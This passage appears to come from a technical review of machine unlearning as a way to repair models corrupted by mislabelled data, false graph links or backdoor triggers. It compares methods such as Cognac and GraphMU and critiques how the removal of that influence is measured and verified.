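$$\mathcal{L}_a = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(V_f), \qquad \mathcal{L}_d = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(V_r)$$

Here $V_f$ contains the identified nodes, $V_r$ contains the remaining training nodes, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the usual classification loss. NegGrad+ combines the same two aims in one objective. Cognac instead gives each aim its own *optimiser*, the routine that turns gradients into parameter changes, with its own step size. Ascent usually works best with a smaller step size than descent. Many optimisers also keep running averages of past gradients, and a shared optimiser would mix gradients that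 have opposing effects on the parameters. Kolipaka and colleagues call this half of Cognac AC/DC, for "ascent descent decoupled".

Ascent suits wrong labels better than false links. Papers joined by a false link usually have correct labels, so ascent pushes the model away from right answers, and the other steps have to undo the harm. This may explain why Cognac reduced accuracy outside the affected classes more after false links than after swapped labels. On Cora, that accuracy fell by an average of 4.5 points after false links and 2.9 after swapped labels. On CS, a graph linking computer scientists who have written papers together, it fell by 1.4 points after false links and 0.4 after swapped labels.

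### The experiments

Kolipaka and colleagues used ten graphs of citations, co-authorships and products bought together, including Cora and ogbn-arxiv. They corrupted each graph either by adding false links between nodes of two chosen classes or by swapping labels between those classes. They did not try to hide the attacks. The share of training nodes with swapped labels ranged from 1.45% on CoraFull to 38.96% on PubMed.

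They tuned every method with 100 trials for each combination of attack, graph and discovery rate. They chose the trial with the highest average of two validation accuracies, one on the affected classes and one on everything else.

The developer has more help than the 5% discovery rate suggests. On Cora, about 222 of the 1,491 training nodes had wrong labels, so at a 5% discovery rate she has found 11 of them. But the tuning also uses a validation set of about 500 nodes, apparently with correct labels, and requires her to know which two classes are affected. Lingam and colleagues' objection to large, clean validation sets applies here too. All the methods received the same help, so it weakens the comparison between them less than it weakens the claim about 5%.

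Earlier graph methods mostly failed to restore accuracy on the affected classes, even when the developer had found all the corruption. GNNDelete did reasonably well in some settings. UtU failed because it doesn't change the weights. Kolipaka and colleagues suggest that MEGU and SCRUB are hurt by a loss term that keeps predictions close to the original model's, including those for undetected corrupted nodes.

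Two methods that ignore the graph's structure, AC/DC alone and ordinary fine-tuning without the identified nodes, did better than the graph methods, and each sometimes matched retraining. Cognac usually beat retraining and recovered most of the lost accuracy when 5% of the corruption was identified. On ogbn-arxiv, where 3.14% of the training nodes had swapped labels, it outperformed retraining by more than 10%.

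The next table gives accuracy in percent for Cognac and for each of its halves alone. The oracle is a model trained on the fully correct graph.

| Model | CS, affected classes | CS, other classes | Cora, affected classes | Cora, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.3 | 89.8 | 51.4 | 60.6 |
| Contrastive half only | 47.2 | 89.8 | 42.1 | 60.5 |
| AC/DC only | 67.2 | 86.6 | 59.9 | 61.3 |
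| Cognac | 79.3 | 82.3 | 75.5 | 56.6 |
| Oracle | 90.1 | 90.0 | 71.1 | 60.7 |

On CS, Cognac closed 76% of the gap to the oracle on the affected classes, while AC/DC alone closed 50%. The contrastive half on its own achieved little on CS and worsened performance on the affected classes on Cora, probably because its loss doesn't use labels. It seems to help when combined with AC/DC, which does use them.

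However, accuracy on the other classes of CS fell from 89.8% to 82.3%. Only two of the 15 classes in CS were affected, so if all the classes were the same size, overall accuracy would have fallen from 83.7% to 81.9%, despite the large gain on those two. Real classes vary in size, and the average losses on CS given above were much smaller than 7.5 points, so this may be an unusually bad case. The developer should still check how many inputs each accuracy covers before she replaces the model.

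### How a model can beat the oracle

On Cora's affected classes, Cognac reached 75.5%, more than the oracle's 71.1%, although the oracle had learned from fully correct data.

Part of the explanation is that a model that predicts the two affected classes more often gets more of their nodes right and more of the other nodes wrong. Cognac was 4.1 points less accurate than the oracle on the other classes. The average of the accuracies on the affected and other classes is about 66% for both models. The tuning maximised this average, so a gain on the affected classes could offset a loss on the others.

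The oracle was also a weak model. It was trained on 1,491 correctly labelled nodes but scored only 71.1% and 60.7%, well below what other GCNs have reached on Cora with far fewer labels. A model this weak would probably improve with almost any further training, including Cognac's descent steps.

The benchmark by Jain and colleagues contains a similar result. In a test that deleted random, uncorrupted nodes from ogbn-arxiv, Cognac scored 68%, compared with 61% for the original model and 60% for the retrained one. There was no planted corruption to repair, so the improvement most likely came from the extra training steps. The oracle's accuracy depends on how well the researchers trained it as well as on clean data, so it isn't necessarily an upper limit.

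The size of Cognac's lead is uncertain too. Another table in the paper by Kolipaka and colleagues lists the same two Cognac scores for Cora alongside 69.2% and 58.4% for an oracle and 40.0% and 61.4% for an original model. The runs or the attacks must have differed, but the paper doesn't explain why the Cognac scores are identical.

### Larger identified sets and triggers

In a further test, Kolipaka and colleagues swapped many more labels and marked all the affected nodes for deletion. On an Amazon product graph where the identified set contained a quarter of the training nodes, Cognac raised accuracy on the affected classes from 49.0% to 83.7%, while SCRUB reached 72.6%. On DBLP, a citation network, SCRUB scored 82.1% and Cognac 81.7%. The two were also about equal on Cora at a 5% discovery rate with a GAT instead of a GCN. The evidence that existing methods fail is therefore much stronger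 for the graph methods than for SCRUB, which was designed for independent examples.

They also tested a backdoor attack by setting certain features to 1 on some nodes of one class, the victim class, and giving those nodes a false label. The table shows accuracy on the affected data, in percent.

| Model | Photo | Cora | CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.9 | 25.6 | 0.0 |
| Retrained | 92.0 | 46.9 | 92.8 |
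| GNNDelete | 0.0 | 40.8 | 0.0 |
| MEGU | 17.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| SCRUB | 92.7 | 64.1 | 72.1 |
| Cognac | 91.1 | 78.2 | 93.6 |

This suggests that Cognac can repair more than confusion between two classes, although Kolipaka and colleagues say a stronger attack is possible. On Photo and CS, retraining did about as well.

MEGU did much better in an earlier test in Kolipaka's thesis. She injected 50 nodes with a trigger into Cora, after which the model gave 98.5% of triggered nodes the attacker's label. Unlearning the injected nodes with MEGU reduced this to 9.2%, and SCRUB reduced it to zero. The two tests used different attacks and different measurements. If a model gives triggered nodes some other wrong label, both the attack's success rate and the model's accuracy are low, so a developer who wants correct predictions should measure both.

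### Keeping mislabelled nodes in the graph

Cognac's accuracy on the affected classes sometimes fell as the developer identified more of the corruption. Kolipaka and colleagues suggest that this happens because deleting more mislabelled nodes also removes more correct links, so the neighbours' averages differ from those the network learned to use.

They tested this on Cora by running each method both with and without the identified nodes' links. With swapped labels, the original model scored 42.0% on the affected classes and the oracle scored 73.0%.

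| Method | 25% found, links kept | 25% found, links cut | All found, links kept | All found, links cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognac | 64.8 | 67.8 | 77.2 | 69.3 |
| AC/DC only | 61.7 | 58.8 | 63.7 | 54.3 |
| SCRUB | 45.7 | 60.7 | 41.1 | 29.0 |
| MEGU | 40.8 | 33.4 | 41.2 | 32.1 |
| GNNDelete | 35.2 | 50.2 | 21.9 | 30.2 |

Keeping the links helped every method except GNNDelete when the developer had found all the wrong labels, but the results were mixed when she had found only a quarter. SCRUB with cut links got much worse as more of the wrong labels were identified, and ended up performing worse than the original model. If the developer can tell that only the labels are wrong, she should probably stop using those labels but leave the nodes in the graph, especially when many nodes are mislabeled.

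### Is Cognac faster than retraining?

According to the abstract, Cognac beats retraining without the identified set "and is 8x more efficient", which reads as a comparison with retraining. The only eightfold difference the paper states explicitly is with MEGU, and only in the time taken to choose affected nodes. For 3,160 nodes, Cognac took 0.054 seconds and MEGU took 0.432 seconds.

Kolipaka and colleagues report large savings over retraining, but they limited every unlearning run to a quarter of the original training time, so every method they tested was at least four times as fast as the original training by design. The limit applied to each run separately, so 100 tuning trials that each used the full limit would take as long as 25 full training runs. They report that Cognac's results vary little with its settings, so a developer might need far fewer trials.

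Jain and colleagues ran Cognac at its default settings after deleting 10% of the training nodes at random. Times are in seconds and the other figures, including fidelity to the retrained model, are in percent.

| Graph | Retraining time | Cognac time | Retrained accuracy | Cognac accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.65 | 2.16 | 88 | 84 | 90 |
| CiteSeer | 0.66 | 1.00 | 73 | 68 | 87 |
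| Photo | 0.90 | 1.45 | 93 | 92 | 97 |
| Amazon-Ratings | 1.70 | 3.53 | 43 | 45 | 81 |
| Roman-Empire | 1.77 | 1.23 | 41 | 51 | 65 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 9.90 | 30.48 | 60 | 68 | 81 |
| Reddit | 96.73 | 197.43 | – | – | – |

Cognac took longer than retraining on six of the seven graphs, and about three times as long on Cora and ogbn-arxiv. On Reddit it needed 14.5 gigabytes of memory, compared with 2.9 for retraining, though the only other unlearning method that finished was ETR. A developer could stop Cognac earlier, as Kolipaka and colleagues did, but the benchmark doesn't test how much this would reduce accuracy.

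Jain and colleagues conclude that Cognac fails on efficiency and only partly succeeds on utility and forgetting. Their finding on speed is relevant to any developer, but their finding on utility is less relevant to one who is correcting a model. A method scores higher on utility when it agrees with a retrained model (fidelity), and retraining can preserve the effect of undiscovered corruption. If Cognac corrects more errors than retraining does, its fidelity should be low on the nodes it corrects. At default settings Cognac usually doesn't save time, so the reason to choose it is that it may produce a better model.

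### When neighbours belong to different classes

Cognac pulls affected nodes towards their neighbours, which helps if linked nodes usually share a class. Kolipaka and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on this property, called homophily, and leave graphs with little of it to future work.

If most of a node's neighbours belong to other classes, Cognac's contrastive loss would tend to make the node resemble the wrong classes. The benchmark includes two graphs with many such nodes, Amazon-Ratings and Roman-Empire, and Cognac didn't reduce accuracy on either. On Roman-Empire it was 10 points more accurate than the retrained model. But the benchmark deleted ordinary nodes, and the gain may again come from extra training, so the result doesn't show that Cognac can repair corruption on such graphs.

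False links cause the same problem on homophilous graphs. On PubMed, the attack increased the number of links by about a third. A developer who has found 5% of the false links still has the other 95% in her graph, so many of the neighbours that Cognac treats as good examples would be ones the attacker chose.

### Repairing the neighbourhood by fine-tuning

Wu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *GraphMU*, propose a gentler repair that has no ascent step. It works as follows.

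1. Locate the corrupted nodes, features or links.
2. Build small graphs from the neighbourhoods of the corrupted items, leaving out the items themselves.
3. Fine-tune all the layers of the existing network on these cleaned neighbourhoods.

On the five-node path from earlier, GraphMU would remove C and train on the labels of A and E, which would raise the weight from 2/3 towards 1.

GraphMU can be used whether the developer knows exactly which items are corrupted, only what proportion are, or neither. If she has no list of the corrupted items, GraphMU uses a different detector for each kind of corruption. BWGNN, an anomaly-detecting network, looks for injected nodes. Jaccard similarity, which measures how many features two nodes share, finds suspicious links. SimRank, which rates two nodes as similar if their neighbours are similar, helps to find altered features. Wu, Cao and colleagues tested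 GraphMU on four citation networks and four attacks, and report that it restored the accuracy of poisoned models.

Detector errors probably do less harm in GraphMU than in Cognac. If the detector wrongly flags a clean node, GraphMU leaves that node out of its fine-tuning data, while Cognac trains the network away from the node's correct label. Missed corruption is a problem for both methods, but GraphMU may be more exposed to it because it fine-tunes in the neighbourhoods where corruption is most likely, and any bad label missed there becomes a larger share of the training data.

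Fine-tuning on clean neighbourhoods also does little against a backdoor, for the same reason as fine-tuning on clean images. GCleaner, a 2024 method for removing backdoors from graph neural networks, starts by recovering the trigger. A developer with a good copy of the trigger can add it to clean nodes and train the network to ignore it, even if she hasn't found any poisoned nodes. This would not help against swapped labels, which have no trigger to recover.

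The identified set may be part of an attack. Zhang and colleagues describe planted nodes that do their damage once the developer unlearns them. The attacker limits the number of new links, because new accounts usually have few connections and an unusual number could trigger a fraud detector. Cognac and GraphMU predate this attack. A developer using either should keep a copy of the original model and compare accuracy on all classes before and after the correction, including classes that seemed unaffected.

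## How to check that the influence has been removed

A developer who wants to know whether her correction has worked may be asking any of four questions:

- Has the model stopped making the mistakes that the corruption taught it?
- Does it resemble a model that never learned from the identified set?
- Did whoever was responsible actually carry out the unlearning procedure?
- Will the mistakes stay away when somebody trains the model further?

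A model retrained without the identified set passes any test of resemblance to a retrained model, because it is the model that the test uses for comparison. It can still have a backdoor if some of the poisoned data was not identified. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor remained until they had identified about 80% of the poisoned images.

Low agreement with a retrained model can also be a sign that the correction succeeded. Suppose the retrained model still gives the attacker's label to 60% of triggered images and the corrected model gives it to only 5%. The two models can then agree on at most 45% of those images.

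In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, Cognac's logit distance from the retrained network on Cora was 19.7, compared with 3.1 for MEGU. The benchmark contained nothing for Cognac to correct, though, so the distance doesn't show whether Cognac's changes would have helped.

### Testing for the harm itself

For a backdoor with trigger $t$ and target class $c$, the *attack success rate* is

$$P\big(\hat{y}(x + t) = c \mid y \neq c\big)$$

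or the share of images from other classes that the model puts in the attacker's class once they carry the trigger. A careful test has three steps.

1. Set aside clean images that played no part in the correction or in the choice of its settings, and drop those that really belong to class $c$.
2. Add the trigger to each image, and record how often the model answers $c$ and how often it answers correctly.
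3. Run the same images through the original model and, if possible, through a model trained without any poison.

Passing a test is evidence of unlearning only if the original model fails it. Most of the targeted attacks in Pawelczyk and colleagues' tests, for instance, had never worked on the original model. A model trained without the poison shows the lowest attack success rate to expect after unlearning. That rate may be above zero, since a large sticker may hide part of a road sign and confuse any model.

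Interclass confusion has no trigger, so the test is the model's accuracy on the affected classes, measured against labels from people who didn't make the original mistakes. Each class needs its own accuracy figure, because a model that labels every animal a dog gets all the dogs right but gets every other animal wrong.

These tests cover only the harm the developer knows about. If she has reconstructed the trigger from a few poisoned images, her copy may be slightly wrong, so she should also test it in other positions, sizes and strengths.

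A clean result also has limited precision. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the *rule of three*, a developer who sees no failures in 300 tests with triggered inputs can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. That would still allow up to about 1,000 failures in 100,000 such inputs. The bound applies only to inputs like the ones she sampled, and an attacker can choose others. The tests must also be independent, so ten crops of the same photograph don't count as ten tests.

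### Measuring resemblance to a retrained model

One can compare two models by their parameters, their raw class scores or their predicted classes. Jain and colleagues point out that close parameters suggest similar activations inside the network, but that different parameters can produce the same predictions. For example, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of parameters without changing any output. A large distance between parameters is therefore weak evidence that two models behave differently. Two models can also have close parameters when only one contains a backdoor, because a backdoor that depends on a few weights among millions barely affects the total distance.

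Distances between raw scores have a similar problem. Adding 10 to every raw score doesn't change the probabilities, so two models with identical probabilities can be far apart on this measure.

Fidelity is easier to interpret, but the developer should calculate it separately for inputs inside and outside the affected domain. If affected inputs make up 1% of the test set, a model can reach 99% fidelity while disagreeing with the retrained model on all of them. Fidelity also has a ceiling below 100%. If two models retrained with different random seeds agree on 93% of items, the developer can't expect an unlearned model to agree with a retrained one much more often.

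Fidelity should be high outside the affected domain, because the correction should change little there. Inside the affected domain, accuracy is a better measure than fidelity while some corruption has not been found.

### Membership inference

Unlearning can make it easier to infer that an item was in the training data. An attacker who can query the model before and after the item is deleted can look for a change in the model's confidence on it (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Machine Unlearning*). The description of a test should therefore specify whether the attacker can query one version of the model or both.

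Many evaluations use an attack that is too weak to detect the remaining influence. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy*, distinguish attacks that apply one rule to every example from attacks that fit a separate rule to each. To build the second kind, they train many models, some that learn and then unlearn the example and others that never see it, and compare the two groups' confidence on that example. Separate rules matter because examples differ in difficulty. A confidence of 90% may be normal for a clear picture of a frog but suspicious for a blurred one.

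The tailored attacks were much stronger, so earlier evaluations had overstated how private unlearning methods were. Some methods reduced the exposure of certain deleted examples while increasing that of others, which an average score can hide. Suppose a model perfectly remembers 10 of 1,000 deleted examples and has forgotten the other 990. An attack that is always right on the 10 and no better than guessing on the rest scores 0.505 overall, where 0.5 is guessing, so the model appears to pass the test even though 10 records are exposed.

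Passing a membership test is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that the effect of corrupted data has been removed. A model can retain traces of a poisoned image even though the trigger no longer changes its output, and the trigger can still work after all those traces are gone.

### Planted markers

*Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020) proposes that users add a personal, backdoor-like mark to some of the examples they contribute, which makes their data easier to detect later. After asking for deletion, they query the model with marked inputs. If the model still predicts the label they chose for the mark, it has probably kept their data.

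A few queries can be enough to check whether the data was removed. Suppose the mark works 80% of the time when the data is still in use and 10% of the time, by chance, when it has been removed. If the user decides that her data remains when at least five of ten queries succeed, she will wrongly accuse a company that removed the data about 0.2% of the time and wrongly clear a company that kept it about 0.6% of the time.

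The Gaussian poisons used by Pawelczyk and colleagues are another kind of marker, good for detecting incomplete removal but not for measuring harm.

A mark is most informative about corruption that resembles it. Selective Synaptic Dampening removes patch triggers but fails on classes with confused labels, so a developer who tested it only with a patch would greatly overestimate how well it removes the influence of mislabelled cat images. She also has to add marks before training, when she doesn't yet know that anything is wrong.

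A practitioner can still test the unlearning method on a copy of her data. She corrupts the copy in the way she suspects the original was corrupted, trains a model on it, and gives the method only a tenth of the items she corrupted. This takes at least one extra training run, but because she knows which items she corrupted, she can check directly whether their influence has been removed.

### Can the weights prove that unlearning took place?

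*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that no one can prove from a model's parameters alone that the influence of the training data has been removed.

1. Many definitions count a model as having unlearned an example if its parameters are ones that training without the example could have produced.
2. Each training step depends on a batch only through its average gradient, and different batches can have nearly the same average gradient.
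3. For each step that used the example, there can therefore be a batch without it that would have moved the parameters in almost the same way.
4. Together, these batches form a possible training history that never uses the example and ends at the existing parameters.
5. The untouched model then counts both as having learned from the example and as having unlearned it.

The simplest example is the earlier problem of fitting one number to several values. From any starting point, a batch containing 2 and 4 produces the same step as a batch containing 3 and 3, because both have a mean of 3. So we can't tell from the final fit whether 2 was in the data.

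Thudi and colleagues extend the argument to training logs. A *proof of learning* is a log of saved parameters and batches, which a verifier checks by recomputing individual steps. If $w_t$ are the parameters at step $t$ and $g(w_t, x_t)$ is the result of training on batch $x_t$, the verifier accepts the step when

$$\|w_{t+1} - g(w_t, x_t)\| \le \epsilon$$

The tolerance $\epsilon$ is necessary because different computers give slightly different results. The log was designed to stop thieves who have only the finished model from claiming to have trained it. A provider that trained the model already has the original log, so the log alone can't prove that the provider retrained the model. A dishonest provider may therefore pass some checks without removing anything.

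Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the algorithm that produced the model, and that an outsider has to audit whether the company ran that algorithm. The definition of certified removal still holds, since it concerns the probability distribution over an algorithm's outputs. But a certificate is useful only if somebody checks that the company used the certified algorithm.

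The replies mostly challenge the third premise. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) summarises two of these replies. Baluta and colleagues showed that exact substitution is unrealistic in computer arithmetic because small rounding errors grow during training. Suliman and colleagues found that substitute batches usually cause larger errors than the harmless randomness of training, so a verifier could detect the substitution.

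Dixit and colleagues add a geometric argument. They consider all the data points whose gradients match that of a deleted point to within $\epsilon$, and calculate how much of the space of possible data they occupy. For linear regression and networks with one layer, this volume shrinks at least in proportion to $\epsilon$. For a broader class of smooth losses, it is at most proportional to

$$\epsilon^{(d-r)/2}$$

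where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the data and $r$ is roughly the number of directions in which changing the data hardly changes the gradient. With $d - r = 8$, making the tolerance ten times stricter shrinks this bound by a factor of 10,000. A randomly chosen point is therefore very unlikely to be a good substitute, and any point that does work will probably look unusual to an auditor who inspects the batches.

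This makes false claims harder to sustain, but the weights still aren't reliable evidence that the influence was removed. The volume bound is weak when $r$ is close to $d$, and a set with small volume isn't necessarily empty. Dixit and colleagues accept that substitution is feasible, and their proposed check requires access to the training batches. Poisoned datasets can also contain near-duplicates by design. If a hundred images carry the same trigger and the same wrong label, one can replace another with hardly any change in the gradient.

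*zkUnlearner* (2025) instead uses *zero-knowledge proofs*, which use cryptography to show that a computation was correct without revealing the private data involved. Its security requirements explicitly include resistance to this kind of substitution. Even a perfect proof would cover only the examples listed for removal, so a backdoor could still work if the list was incomplete.

For a developer correcting her own model, an audit is useful for confirming that the identified items are absent from every batch, including batches drawn from cached or duplicated copies of the dataset. She doesn't need proof that she ran the code.

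### Does the removal last?

A low attack success rate may mean that the backdoor is gone or only that it is suppressed. Zhu and colleagues define *complete backdoor unlearning* as matching a clean model's predictions on both clean and poisoned inputs. But two models can match on those inputs and still respond differently to further training, so the researchers also try to revive the backdoor. They do this with the brief further training described earlier and, in a separate test that leaves the parameters unchanged, by using only queries to find small changes to an image that activate whatever remains of the backdoor.

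The table gives attack success rates, in percent, averaged over ten attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Before any repair, the average was 97.0%.

| Repair method | After repair | After further training | After queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with real poisoned examples | 0.4 | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| BI-BAU | 3.9 | 12.5 | 5.8 |
| SAU | 10.8 | 77.7 | 45.7 |
| PAM | 12.9 | 45.2 | 30.7 |
| ANP | 17.1 | 51.4 | 45.0 |
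| BTI-DBF | 25.5 | 68.3 | 56.2 |
| RNP | 27.2 | 53.0 | 44.8 |

BI-BAU is the version of Zhu and colleagues' own method that can be used without knowing the attacker's target class. Of the five older defences, SAU did best on the usual test, which is done right after repair, but worst after further training. When the trigger was a simple patch, further training raised the attack success rate on the model repaired with SAU from 3.0% to 96.9%.

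For these five defences, the rate climbed above 80% in 15 of the 50 combinations of defence and attack, whereas the paper's summary reports that it did so in most cases.

Fine-tuning with real poisoned examples was meant as an ideal reference, since most defenders don't have any. A developer who has identified a set of them does, so this result is encouraging for her. Against Refool, however, an attack that adds a reflection to the image, further training raised the success rate from 2.6% to 70.8%. Making the removal more durable also lowered average accuracy on clean images, from 90.3% to 87.4% with real poisoned examples and to 84.2% with BI-BAU.

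Any model will learn a backdoor if it is trained further on poisoned examples for long enough. The test therefore needs a control like the one Zhu and colleagues used, a model that never had the backdoor and gets exactly the same extra training. The difference between the two models is the evidence of a surviving backdoor, and the size of that difference will depend on the number of poisoned examples and training passes.

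Routine retraining can bring the harm back even without an attacker. A method such as Potion can remove a backdoor from a model while most of the poisoned images are still in the stored training data. A new version trained on that data will probably learn the backdoor again. The developer should keep a record of the trigger and rerun the tests on every later version.

### Separating the weights from the input graph

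One can separate the two channels through which corruption affects a graph neural network by running both the original and the unlearned model on the graph with the corrupted items, and again with those items removed.

The five-node path A–B–C–D–E shows how to read the result. C holds a corrupted value of 12, the other nodes hold 3, and the correct answer for every node is 3. The table gives the prediction for node A, with the retrained model for reference.

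| Model | C present | C deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Original, weight 2/3 | 3 | 2 |
| Unlearned with GIF, weight 0.81 | 3.67 | 2.44 |
| Retrained, weight 1 | 4.5 | 3 |

The top row shows the effect of deleting C alone. The right-hand column shows the effect of changing the weights once the graph is clean, where GIF covers 44% of the distance from 2 to 3. Testing only on the corrupted graph, as in the left-hand column, would be misleading because the predictions there get worse as the weight improves.

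The top right cell, the original weights on the cleaned graph, is the baseline that the false-link test of GIF lacked.

If the developer has found only some of the corruption, "removed" can only mean that she has removed the items she identified. Researchers who planted the corruption can add a third version of the graph with all of it removed. The difference between the same model's results on this version and on the version without the identified items is the harm that undiscovered items still do through messages. When only labels are wrong and the nodes keep their links, the versions are identical, so only the choice of model affects the results.

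### Testing neighbours by distance

Grouping test nodes by their distance from the nearest identified item gives another clue about which channel is at fault. The next table shows the prediction error under two incomplete repairs, using the same path plus the unconnected node F, which holds 3.

| Distance from C | Weight 0.81, C deleted | Weight 1, C still present |
|---|---|---|
| One hop (B and D) | −0.56 | +2 |
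| Two hops (A and E) | −0.56 | +1.5 |
| Not connected (F) | −0.56 | 0 |

In this example, a wrong weight affects every node equally, while a corrupted item in the graph does most harm to nearby nodes and none to nodes its messages can't reach. In real graphs, nodes near a corrupted item may also differ from distant ones in class or number of links, so the comparison should use near and distant nodes of the same class with similar numbers of links. A dense graph may have hardly any nodes out of reach.

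Links also make the rule of three less reliable. Two neighbouring nodes average many of the same features, so if one passes a test, the other probably will too. Suppose the developer tests 300 nodes in 30 groups of ten, and the nodes in each group always pass or fail together. This amounts to only 30 independent tests, so if none fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10% instead of 1%.

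She can reduce the problem by spreading out her sample. In a network with $k$ layers, the receptive fields of nodes more than $2k$ hops apart don't overlap. For two layers, that means at least five hops. Such nodes may still resemble each other if they come from the same community. To test for a backdoor, she can attach the trigger to one test node at a time, in a fresh copy of the graph each time, so that the triggers don't affect one another.

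### Recovering deleted links

In the unlearning inversion attack, an attacker tries to reconstruct deleted links. Message passing tends to make linked nodes' outputs more alike, and an unlearning method may also leave unusual confidence levels around a deletion. The attacker can use these clues to rank pairs of nodes by how likely they are to have been linked. A membership test on single nodes can miss this kind of leak.

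GNNDelete did poorly on this test, and Jain and colleagues also saw hints of leakage from Cognac, which scored 0.58 on CiteSeer, where guessing scores 0.5. But an attacker might do better than guessing even against a model that never saw the link, because papers that cite each other usually share a topic. The fair comparison is therefore with the retrained model's score, which their table of results for this attack doesn't include.

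A developer who has deleted false links has little reason to care whether somebody can tell that they existed. A high detection score is still worth investigating, because it may mean that the nodes they connected remain distorted.

### GraphMU's validation step

Wu and colleagues, who developed GraphMU, propose checking a repair through the neighbours of each poisoned node. Let $k_1$ be the class that the model predicts for the poisoned node. Their algorithm computes a neighbour's class probabilities before and after the repair and applies one of two rules:

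- If the model also predicted $k_1$ for the neighbour, the probability of $k_1$ must fall.
- If it predicted another class $k_2$ for the neighbour, the probability of $k_2$ must not fall.

Checking neighbours is sensible because a repair can fix the poisoned node's own effect on training and still leave the surrounding predictions distorted. But the rules are poor tests of this. If the neighbour really belongs to $k_1$, the first rule requires a correct prediction to become less certain. Even a drop from 0.900 to 0.899 would satisfy it. A method that changes nothing passes the second rule, and the accompanying text gives a looser version of this rule that also accepts a fall in the probability of $k_1$.

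The algorithm also takes the "before" probabilities from the original graph and the "after" probabilities from the cleaned subgraph. This changes the input and the model at once, so deleting the poisoned node could be enough to pass the check even if the weights stayed the same. Wu and colleagues illustrate the check with heat maps around five nodes in Cora, which is too few to show how often a bad repair would pass.

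A better test would compare the original and repaired weights on the same cleaned graph. It would use the neighbours' true labels where people have checked them, and report how much the probability of the correct class changed across all the affected neighbours. The same measurement on similar nodes far from the corruption would show how much of that change was specific to the repair.
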